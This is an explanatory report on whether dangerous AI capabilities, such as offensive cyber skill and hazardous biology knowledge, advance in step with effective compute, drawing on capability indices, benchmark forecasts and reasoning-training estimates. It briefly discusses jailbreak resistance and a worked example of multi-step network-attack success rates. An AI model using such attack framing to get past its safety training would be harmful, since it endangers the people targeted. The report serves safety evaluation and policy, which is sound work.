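# Whether dangerous AI capabilities advance in step with effective compute

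## Effective compute and what moving in step would mean

Effective compute is the computing power used to train an AI model multiplied by the efficiency of the methods its developers used. Forecasters use it to compare models from different years. Some AI companies and governments use it, or a simpler related measure, to decide when a new model needs safety testing. They reason that a model with far more effective compute than its predecessors will probably be more capable in general, and therefore more likely to have dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks, giving useful help with biological weapons, or working alone for long periods.

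Whether dangerous capabilities keep pace with a general measure is an empirical question, and much policy depends on the answer. Caputo (2025) observed in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that lawmakers in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China largely assumed that more pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text, was the path to more advanced capabilities. Measuring training compute has practical advantages. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, noted in a joint essay with writers from Google DeepMind that developers decide roughly how much compute to use before a training run begins, that auditors can check the amount afterwards, and that it allows comparison between organisations. Tests of dangerous skills can't be run until there is a model to test. If dangerous capabilities keep pace with compute,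 a regulator can examine only the few models above a compute threshold. But if those capabilities can advance faster than compute, a model below the threshold may still have the abilities that worried the regulator.

### From training compute to effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. For a language model, a common approximation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives Epoch AI's estimate of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its pretraining. This count does not measure how well the developer used those operations.

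Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a method needs to reach a given performance. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the compute, it is three times as efficient. Methods here include data as well as architectures and training procedures. Effective compute is the compute used in training multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a developer trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and the next with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and methods three times as efficient, the second model has 4 × 3 = 12 times the effective compute of the first. With the old methods, the developer would have needed 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to match the second model's performance.

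These are realistic figures for a single year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites growth of 4.1 times a year in the compute budgets of notable models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) examined over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of slightly less than threefold a year. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found a halving time of about nine months for image recognition. *The Price of Progress* (2025) used the falling price of running open models to estimate a gain of around threefold a year.

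The efficiency factor is much less certain than the compute factor. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho surveyed the literature and found estimates and error bars ranging from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Ho's best guess was about 10 times, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. In the example above, replacing the 3 with 2 would change the answer from 12 to 8, and replacing it with 10 would change it to 40.

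The multiplier also depends on the size of the training run and on the older method used as the baseline, and better data would not change that. Gundlach and colleagues trained small Transformers, the basis of modern language models, and small LSTMs, an older design. The Transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTMs at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. Anyone who writes "four times the effective compute" into a rule therefore has to specify the baseline and the scale.

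### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers can also ask how much a single improvement is worth. The compute-equivalent gain answers in units of training compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out the calculation:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the improvement.
2. Measure its performance with the improvement.
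3. Estimate the compute C′ that would have produced this better performance without the improvement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A gain of 5 means that the improvement raised performance on that task as much as five times the training compute would have. The gain can vary widely between tasks. One of their cases was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had further trained to follow instructions, using about 0.3% of the original compute. The gain was more than 3,900 on instruction following and more than 130 on some other language benchmarks, but there was no gain on many others. Davidson and colleagues worked from other people's published results, so their figures are rough and often only lower bounds, but such errors can hardly explain a spread from zero to several thousand.

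A dangerous capability could advance faster than effective compute if a technique improved it but did little for other work. A technique that greatly improved the search for software flaws, for example, might barely change a model's overall effective compute. Reasoning training, the reinforcement learning that teaches models to work through problems in long chains of steps, has since raised the same issue on a much larger scale.

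### Four measures that differ

Discussions of AI policy often treat raw training compute, effective compute, pretraining loss and a capability index as if they were interchangeable. Pretraining loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text before any later training, so lower is better. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues start from a standard equation for it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. To account for better methods, the paper replaces N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the year, so that a 2023 model behaves like a larger 2012 one. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it gives the same information on another scale. A perplexity of 10 means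 that the model's prediction of the next token is as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

A capability index combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one score per model. The four measures respond differently to the same change:

| Change | Raw training compute | Effective compute | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
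| Four times the compute, same methods | 4 times | 4 times | Falls | Rises |
| Pretraining methods three times as efficient, same compute | Unchanged | 3 times | Falls | Rises |
| Reasoning training after pretraining | Rises, at first only slightly | Depends on how one estimates efficiency | Unchanged | Rises |
| Tools or longer thinking when people use the model | Unchanged | Usually unchanged | Unchanged | Rises if the benchmark runs allow them |

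Actual models show these gaps. Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, the version of a leading open model from before its later training, with about a fiftieth of the FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI put its effort into later training on a smaller model. Yet GPT-5 scores 150 on Epoch's capability index, against 137 for GPT-4.5, so a regulator who ranked the two by raw compute would have put them in the wrong order.

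Effective compute is a partly circular measure because researchers infer efficiency from performance instead of observing it directly. When a new method raises general scores, the estimate of effective compute rises too, so general capability follows effective compute partly by construction. A specific dangerous capability need not follow it, which is why the question is worth asking. The estimate also depends on which performance is measured. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues inferred efficiency from how well models predict text and deliberately left out improvements made after pretraining, so their version of effective compute would miss reasoning training altogether.

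### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The best-documented capability index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which combines 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It borrows from item response theory, a method that educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

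C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty on this scale, about 145. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, a model must gain about 35 capability points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, it must gain about 13.

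Epoch's software estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the available scores. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Anthropic has an internal version, the AECI, for which it selects the tests. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* reports that Anthropic used 11 evaluations for Claude Opus 4.8, down from 25 at earlier launches, and that nearly all the values on the new chart shifted slightly.

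The ECI uses no information about compute or release dates, so any link between the index and compute is a finding, not an assumption. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) looked for that link in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, using three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained with a single recipe at several sizes. They modelled capability as rising linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Based on their average slope and where they place the two anchor models, ten times the compute with unchanged methods adds roughly nine ECI points. The slopes for the three families were quite different, so this conversion is only a rough guide.

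Ho, Denain and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully describe what a model can do. They found that Anthropic's Claude models scored higher than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and lower on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on the image benchmark. They took this as weak evidence that developers aim for different strengths.

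The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add 34 to build a separate Cyber ECI, according to its *Domain-specific ECI*. Using the general index to judge offensive cyber skill therefore means predicting that skill from performance on other kinds of tasks.

### Three tests of moving in step

"In step" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them may say little about another.

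**The ranking test** checks whether more capable models score higher on dangerous tasks. It needs only a correlation across models. Ho, Denain and colleagues made a similar comparison between the index and the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon (an R² of 0.85). Individual benchmarks did worse, with a median R² of 0.62 among the 18 that had enough data. A pass on this test justifies examining the most capable models first, but not much more, because nearly every ability of AI models has improved over the years, and any two rising quantities will correlate.

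**The timing test** checks whether a dangerous capability appears when the trend predicts. Forecasters have to fix the trend before they know the result, and the outcome can depend on whether they predict a date or an index score. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards, a change that roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. A forecaster in March 2023, when GPT-4 stood at about 126, might have expected some cyber skill to appear at 150. At 8 points a year, the best score would have reached 150 in early 2026, but GPT-5 reached it in August 2025. If the skill appeared with GPT-5, it would be half a year earlier than the predicted date but exactly at the predicted score. The early date would then show that general progress had sped up, not that cyber skill had advanced faster than general progress.

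**The equal-score test** is whether two models with the same general score are equally dangerous. It is the strictest test, and it matters most for a rule that exempts every model below a threshold. The result depends on the residual, the gap between a model's result in one area and the result its general score predicts. In Epoch's example, a model with a general ECI of 155 performs on mathematics like a model at 160, a residual of +5. The newest models are also uneven across areas. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. On software engineering, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167.

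The domain scores suit this last test better than the timing test. Epoch scales them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they can show a one-off jump or an unusually specialised model, but not a whole domain that has been improving faster than the general index for years.

### Sudden jumps and true departures

A dangerous ability can appear abruptly even when all the skills it depends on improve smoothly. Suppose an attack on a company's network takes 32 steps and fails if any one of them fails. An AI agent that completes each step 90% of the time has a 0.90³², or about 3%, chance of finishing the attack. If its success rate on each step rises to 98%, its chance of finishing rises to 0.98³², or about 52%.

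Under the ECI formula, if reliability on a single step rose with the index as steeply as ARC-AGI scores do, going from 90% to 98% would take about eight points, or roughly half a year at the recent pace. The chance of a complete attack would be below 0.1% four points before that rise began, 3% at its start, and then 23%, 52% and 76% at further intervals of four points. An evaluator who recorded only completed attacks would see none for years, then a working attacker within months. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the agent gets one try at each. Real agents can often retry or find another way in, so results on practice networks, such as those for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, may not follow this curve closely.

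This threshold effect is compatible with moving in step, because every model with the same index would still have the same reliability per step and the same chance of completing the attack. In a true departure, two models have the same index, but one succeeds at 90% of the steps and the other at 98%. Their chances of completing the attack are again 3% and 52%, so someone who sees only the second model's completed attacks cannot tell whether they reflect a threshold effect or a departure. Scores on the individual steps, or results from other models with the same index, can distinguish the two. The expected curve also needs the right shape, because a straight line drawn through the sequence above would produce large residuals where no departure exists.

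The two cases call for different precautions. Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start below the capability level believed to be hazardous. A buffer of eight or ten index points would give useful warning of the 32-step attack. It helps against a departure only if the residual is smaller than the buffer, and we can't know that in advance from the index. Small residuals are also hard to distinguish from error. Epoch's 90% interval for Gemini 3 Pro, the highest-scoring model in its data at the end of 2025, ran from 151.5 to 158.4, so a gap of two or three points between a model's cyber score and its general score may only be error.

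## Predicting dangerous-capability scores from a general score

Most abilities of language models improve together. A model that does better at mathematics usually writes better code too, and in most comparisons it also scores higher on tests of knowledge about viruses and software flaws. If this pattern were reliable enough, a regulator could measure general ability once and infer the dangerous skills from it. Researchers testing this idea have found high correlations between scores across existing models, but their predictions of scores that nobody had yet measured have a mixed record.

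### A few components behind many benchmarks

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 pretrained models from 21 families. One family, for example, is Meta's Llama 2, which has versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English.

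Ruan and colleagues then applied principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated measurements with a few weighted averages. The first component is the weighted average on which the models differ most, and each later component captures as much as possible of the remaining differences. Every benchmark contributed to the first component, a kind of general ability, which accounted for nearly 80% of the variance in scores. The first three components together accounted for about 97%. Mathematics and code had the most weight in the second component, which they called reasoning. They called the third programming.

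Their method connects compute to a difficult task in three steps:

1. Calculate each model's component scores, S, from ordinary benchmarks.
2. Within each family f, relate those scores to training compute C: S = θ_f log C + ν_f.
3. Across all families, relate the scores to success on the difficult task: log-odds of success = β·S + α.

θ_f and ν_f differ between families because some developers get more ability out of each operation, while β and α are the same for every model. Ruan and colleagues therefore assume that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into general abilities, and that two models with the same component scores will do equally well on the difficult task. The second assumption is the equal-score test with three scores instead of one.

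In the second step, a straight line fitted the first component well in each family, with an R² above 0.9. Ruan and colleagues also use such a line to express a model's effective compute in "Llama-2-equivalent" FLOP, the training compute a Llama 2 model would have needed to match that model's performance.

To test the third step, Ruan and colleagues fitted their equations to 47 models that had used no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, then predicted the scores of 30 larger models. The tasks included some that earlier researchers had called emergent because scores on them seemed to jump without warning. The component scores predicted those jumps well. Raw training compute was a much worse predictor, because some model families gain more capability per FLOP than others. The team published its formulas in May 2024, and the predictions remained accurate when checked that September against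 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B.

Their test on agents is the one closest to dangerous capabilities. On two benchmarks where a model has to act over many rounds, they set aside the best tenth of the models and predicted their scores from those of the weaker models. The predictions were accurate, but they covered only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and only GPT-4 on the other. The formula also gave programming scores a large weight, so the result is better evidence that a small set of numbers can predict these scores than that a single number can.

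### Hazardous knowledge

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, applied a similar analysis directly to hazardous knowledge. They mainly asked whether benchmarks that developers present as measures of safety really measure general capability. One benchmark they examined was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions testing knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help an attacker.

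They calculated a general score for 26 chat models from the first component of 12 ordinary benchmarks, which explained about 71% of the variance. They then calculated rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models. With the signs set so that a positive number means more hazardous knowledge in more capable models, the results were:

| Hazardous knowledge | Correlation with general score | Correlation with training compute |
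|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chemistry | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The average correlation between two of the ordinary benchmarks was 0.68, so the general score predicted hazardous knowledge better than one ordinary benchmark usually predicts another. A composite has an advantage in this comparison, though, because the noise in its parts partly cancels out. Raw compute predicted hazardous knowledge as well as the general score did, at least among the 21 models whose compute Ren and colleagues could estimate.

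The method doesn't produce high correlations for everything. Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, correlated with the general score at between −0.28 and −0.43. Two equally capable models can therefore differ considerably in how easily a malicious user can extract harmful information from them.

WMDP also tests only knowledge. Google DeepMind uses similar questions in its safety testing, and its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes such information as necessary but not sufficient for helping an attacker. The correlations in the table are strong evidence that hazardous knowledge increases with general ability across a wide range of models, but much weaker evidence about whether a model can carry out an attack.

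### Boundaries that held and one that moved

A regulator usually wants to know the highest capability a developer could get from a given amount of compute, not the average. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated this upper limit in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They used existing test results for roughly 5,000 models, mostly from a public leaderboard for open models, and tested about 2,400 more models themselves. Nearly all the models were post-trained, meaning trained further after pretraining.

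For each of six benchmarks they fitted an S-shaped curve:

q = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + bz)))

Here z is the logarithm of pretraining FLOP, y₀ is the lowest score on the curve, L is the distance from there to the ceiling, and a and b set the curve's position and steepness. They chose the curve so that 98% of models at a given level of compute would score below q. They preferred this to the single best score, which is sometimes a fluke. One tiny Llama model, whose name began with "Benchmaxx", scored 48% on hard mathematics problems, while the next-best model with the same base scored 8%. At 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the estimate for DeepSeek-V3, the curve gives 56% on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, and 54% on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems.

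Zhang and colleagues then divided the leaderboard models into four periods, fitted the curve to one period and checked it against the next. On four of the benchmarks, which test knowledge, graduate-level science and several kinds of reasoning, the share of new models below the old curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Too many new models beat the curve on MATH and, to a lesser extent, on a benchmark for following instructions.

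This test is less demanding than it may seem. Each period after the first lasted only three months, and many of the models were variants of a few base models such as Llama 3 8B. An error of two points also means that twice as many models as intended could exceed the boundary. A horizontal line that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the curve. The additional models are better evidence because they extend to March 2026. The old boundaries still held for most tasks a year later, with MATH again the main exception.

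The exception matters because it moved so far. For models with 13 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the attainable MATH score rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end, while the attainable MMLU-Pro score rose from 15% to 52%. Some of this came from extra compute, since developers now train small models on far more text, but that would not explain why mathematics gained so much more than knowledge. A comparison with base models suggests that post-training added a lot of mathematical skill but little knowledge. Before any further training, base models already scored close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but well below it on MATH.

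None of the six benchmarks measures a dangerous capability, but if the pattern carries over, WMDP-style knowledge should track pretraining compute closely. Finding and exploiting software flaws may be more like mathematics, because both take long chains of reasoning and a computer can often check the result. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the component analysis and found that only the first component's boundary clearly rose with compute. The boundaries for the second and third were almost flat, so compute was little help in predicting the specialised strengths that distinguish models.

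### A forecast from 2025 and what happened

The studies so far mostly describe models that already existed. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) made dated predictions about future ones. The team worked at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and in the MATS research programme. The paper came out in February 2025, so most of its predictions can now be compared with results.

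The researchers first tested six methods on 38 older models, fitting each method to earlier releases and predicting later ones. For the best models at each date, the most accurate method predicted the first principal component from release date and then the benchmark score from that component, with a typical error of 8 percentage points. Replacing the component with a model's Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, gave an error of 9.5 points. Predicting the benchmark score directly from training compute gave an error of 12 points, and predicting Elo from compute and then the score from Elo gave an error of 20 points.

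Pimpale and colleagues chose the Elo method because ratings were available for almost all leading models, whereas most developers had stopped publishing their training compute. The forecast has two steps. A straight line predicts the best Elo rating at a future date, and an S-shaped curve converts that rating into a benchmark score. They applied it to three benchmarks for agents:

- Cybench has 40 security challenges, in which the agent breaks into deliberately vulnerable software or solves similar puzzles to find a hidden piece of text.
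- SWE-bench Verified asks the agent to fix real bugs in open-source software.
- RE-Bench sets machine-learning research tasks, with a score of 1 for the human expert baseline.

Each forecast also depended on elicitation, the effort put into getting the best performance out of a model. Pimpale and colleagues used only results from simple scaffolds for the low-elicitation forecast, and added the best published results for the high-elicitation forecast. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their own scaffold and 62% with the best public one.

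| | Cybench | SWE-bench Verified | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-elicitation forecast for January 2026 | 55% | 54% | 0.73 |
| High-elicitation forecast for January 2026 | 66% | 87% | None |
| Best published score around that date | 82% or 89% | About 81% | No comparable figure |
| Forecast date for 90%, or for 1 on RE-Bench | December 2026 | March 2026 | December 2026 |
| 95% interval for that date | April 2026 to April 2029 | October 2025 to September 2027 | August 2025 to May 2033 |
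| Actual date | February 2026 | April 2026 | Unclear |

The dates for Cybench and SWE-bench Verified assume high elicitation, and the date for RE-Bench assumes low elicitation.

Cybench scores rose much faster than forecast. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists 82% for Claude Opus 4.5 (released in November 2025) and 93% for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Anthropic (2026) reported 89% and 100% for the same models in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, using 35 of the 40 challenges. On either set of figures, the high-elicitation forecast for January was at least 16 points too low. A model passed 90% ten months before the central estimate and two months before the earliest date in the 95% interval.

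The high-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified was slightly too fast. Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 87% by January. The best score in the comparison table of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, from November 2025, was 77%, and Anthropic announced about 81% for Opus 4.5 later that month. The forecast date for 90% was nearly right, because Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The low-elicitation forecasts were probably too slow on both benchmarks, since published scores were about 27 points higher, but a strict test would require running the original simple scaffold on the newer models.

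The RE-Bench results don't show whether the forecast was right. In November 2025 Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro did better on RE-Bench than the Gemini 2.5 models but still scored substantially below the company's alert threshold. There is no overall score on the same scale to compare with the 0.73. The forecast for expert-level performance would be hard to prove wrong in any case, because its interval spans almost eight years.

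Much of the error in the Cybench forecast probably lies in the step from general ability to cyber skill. If general ability had simply grown faster than the straight-line forecast, models should have reached the predicted scores early on both Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, but they did so only on Cybench.

Two explanations fit this. One is that the best Cybench scores of early 2025 may have understated what models could already do, which would mean that part of the apparent jump was better measurement. Pimpale and colleagues noted that people had put far less effort into eliciting good performance on Cybench, and their high and low forecasts differed by only 11 points there, against 33 on SWE-bench Verified. The other is reasoning training, which nearly all the models behind the forecast predated. Pimpale and colleagues warned that it could make their estimates too conservative. If it helped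 more with security challenges than with the abilities that Elo ratings reflect, cyber skill did pull ahead of general ability. These scores alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### High correlation, poor prediction at the frontier

How can general ability correlate so well with hazardous knowledge, and still leave errors this large for the newest models? Much of the answer is what statisticians call restricted range. A correlation depends on how widely the models in the sample differ, as well as on how closely the two scores are related. Here are six imaginary models, with both scores on the same scale:

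| Model | General score | Cyber score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 130 | 130 | 0 |
| Frontier 1 | 150 | 156 | +6 |
| Frontier 2 | 152 | 152 | 0 |
| Frontier 3 | 154 | 148 | −6 |

The correlation between general scores and dangerous-capability scores is 0.99 across all six models, but −1 among the three frontier models, which matter most. The general score ranks those three in exactly the reverse order of their dangerous-capability scores, so the overall correlation alone would be misleading.

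The table is an extreme case, but the effect also appears with more realistic numbers. Suppose general ability explains 80% of the variance on a benchmark, roughly the share that Ruan and colleagues found for their first component. Now take a group of frontier models whose general scores have a fifth of the whole sample's standard deviation, and so a twenty-fifth of its variance. If the residuals stay the same size, general ability explains just 14% of the variance within this group.

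The high correlations come from very broad samples of models. Ren and colleagues used models ranging from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, which is hundreds of times larger. The smallest models know little about any subject, so almost any test of knowledge would produce a high correlation across such a sample. Ho, Denain and colleagues also used a broad sample when they found an R² of 0.85 between Epoch AI's capability index and the time horizon, so the relationship might not hold as strongly among leading models released around the same time.

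Real frontier models show some of the same scatter. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* page compares four leading models from 2025 whose scores on the general index lie between 145 and 153. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, the models rank in the same order as on the index, but their scores range from 5% to 31%. On GDPval, which uses tasks from professional work, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro (43% versus 40%) despite its lower index score (148 versus 153).

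The same problem arises when predicting from compute instead of a general score. When Zhang and colleagues examined frontier models separately, scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, clearly rose with training FLOP, but scores on two mathematics tests did not. This may be partly because the range was narrow and strong models were already close to full marks.

### Counting the error in months

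A defender of the general score can accept all of this and reply that the size of the residual matters more than the correlation among frontier models. A regulator needs to know roughly when any model will reach a dangerous level, and seldom needs to know which of three nearly equal models is the most dangerous. The largest residual in the table above is 6 points, which is an error of about five months at the recent pace of about 15 index points a year.

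This reply works if residuals are stable. If cyber skill is always five months ahead of the general trend, the forecaster can remove the error by subtracting five months from every predicted date. If the lead varies between zero and ten months, the forecaster can plan for a ten-month lead. Epoch AI has expressed a residual in months, estimating that Claude Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of trend in exploiting software flaws.

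The Cybench forecast provides a check on how stable one such residual was. Its high-elicitation figures, 66% in January 2026 and 90% in December 2026, define an S-shaped curve that gives a predicted date for each actual score. The scores for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 come from TakeoverBench, a website that tracks dangerous capabilities, and the two later scores come from *Scalable Delphi*.

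| Model | Release | Cybench score | Date on the forecast curve | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 38% | May 2025 | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 55% | October 2025 | Under a month |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 82% | July 2026 | 8 months early |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 93% | March 2027 | 13 months early |

The forecast was almost exactly right until September 2025, but by the end of November it was eight months behind. A regulator who checked its record earlier that autumn would have seen little reason for a safety margin. The last row is the least reliable, because near the top of the scale a single extra challenge out of 40 shifts the result by three months or more, but the change between September and November is too large for this to explain.

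One benchmark is a small sample, and averaging over many cyber benchmarks would reduce the noise. Refitting the curve after each release would also have improved the forecasts. But refitting corrects a forecast only after the surprising model exists, which is too late for a rule for deciding in advance which models need testing.

The safety buffer that Davidson and colleagues suggested would help, but it would bring many more models under the rule. If the index rises 15 points a year, covering an eight-month error means starting precautions 10 points below the level that causes concern. Past residuals are a reasonable guide to how wide the buffer should be as long as developers keep improving models in much the same way. When developers adopt a new training method that favours some skills over others, there is no record from which to estimate the width.

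## Reasoning training from GPT-4o to o3

Developers adopted such a method in 2024. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May, its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September, and o3 in April 2025. In those eleven months, the company's best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 128 to 147, according to the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. At the earlier pace of about 8 points a year, the leading models would have taken more than two years to gain as much. Yet the pretrained models at the start and end of this period predicted text almost equally well.

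### How reasoning training works

Reasoning training starts with a model that has already learned to predict text. It relies on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programming tasks with automatic tests. Details vary between developers, but a typical procedure is:

1. The developer trains the model on some worked solutions, so that it gets used to writing out intermediate steps.
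2. The model attempts a problem several times, each time writing a long chain of steps before its final answer.
3. A program checks each answer and assigns a reward, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.
5. The developer repeats this over many problems, with harder ones as the model improves.

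The reward depends only on the result, so the model can learn methods that nobody showed it. Habits such as checking a calculation or abandoning a failed approach become more common because attempts that include them succeed more often.

A pretrained model already has much of the knowledge it needs for reasoning. It might solve a certain algebra problem in two attempts out of sixteen, and reasoning training makes the successful approach its usual one. That helps explain why the method took so little compute at first. Epoch AI estimates that until about September 2024, most developers used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training. At that ratio, tripling the later training raises total compute by 2%, while tripling the pretraining nearly triples the total. Epoch judged that, with the new methods, tripling the later training was at least as useful as tripling the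 pretraining.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025 built on DeepSeek-V3, is one of the few for which outsiders can estimate the compute used in each stage of training. V3's pretraining took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. According to Epoch's data, ordinary later training added 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and the further training that produced R1 added 6.1 × 10²³. That last stage raised the total by about 18%.

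The model also learns very little from each attempt. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford compares how much a model can learn from pretraining and from reinforcement learning in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). For most of pretraining, each token provides about 3 bits of new information. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit per attempt, when the model succeeds half the time, and about 0.47 bits when it succeeds 10% of the time. For a 10,000-token attempt, the maximum is 0.0001 bits per token, a thirty-thousandth of the pretraining figure.

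Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning produces such large gains from so little feedback because it teaches a narrow range of tasks in great depth, while pretraining teaches a little of everything. DeepMind's Go program, for example, was far better than any human at Go but couldn't play tic-tac-toe. Ord concedes that counting bits may mislead, since knowing whether a solution worked is more useful than knowing the wording of a random internet comment. But if Ord's guess is right, progress should become less even, with large gains where developers have chosen to train and small ones elsewhere. AI would then improve more at software attacks, whose results a computer can often check, than at most laboratory biology.

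### A gain worth about ten times the compute

In 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training. To convert scores into compute, they fitted an S-shaped curve relating the scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their pretraining compute. They compared each reasoning model with the ordinary model it probably came from.

The gain from GPT-4o to o1 at its high-effort setting was about 9 on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation for o1-preview, o1 at medium effort and o3, and added two mathematics benchmarks: the hardest level of MATH, and OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of an American school competition. They also compared the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without its "extended thinking" mode. The gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate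 of about 10. They thought that most of these reasoning models had used less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors.

The capability index provides a rough check on Ho and Berg's estimate. Judging by the LLaMA families, ten times the compute with unchanged methods adds roughly nine points, and o1 scores 12 to 14 points above the versions of GPT-4o. That gap corresponds to between 20 and 40 times the compute, which is higher than Ho and Berg's central estimate but well within their range.

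The gain varied a lot between tasks. With a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as large on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning models barely improved on GeoBench, where a model guesses a photograph's location, or on a benchmark of creative fiction. OpenAI reported that o1-preview was hardly better than GPT-4o at personal writing and editing. Still, only about 10% of the benchmarks in Epoch's collection showed essentially no improvement, and most of the others rose by more than five percentage points.

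Ease of checking explains some of this pattern but not all of it. Reasoning models did well on AidanBench, which asks for varied and creative answers, and even beat GPT-4.5, a model known for good writing. Ho and Berg concluded that it was hard to predict how much reasoning would help on a given benchmark. They also warned that benchmarks usually consist of closed tasks with checkable answers, so they will overstate how widely the improvement extends.

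Their estimate has weaknesses besides the small amount of data. Pretraining methods were improving at the same time, which distorts the curve and may make the gain look too small. They also didn't know for certain which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. For instance, o3 may have started from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o.

### Equal losses, unequal models

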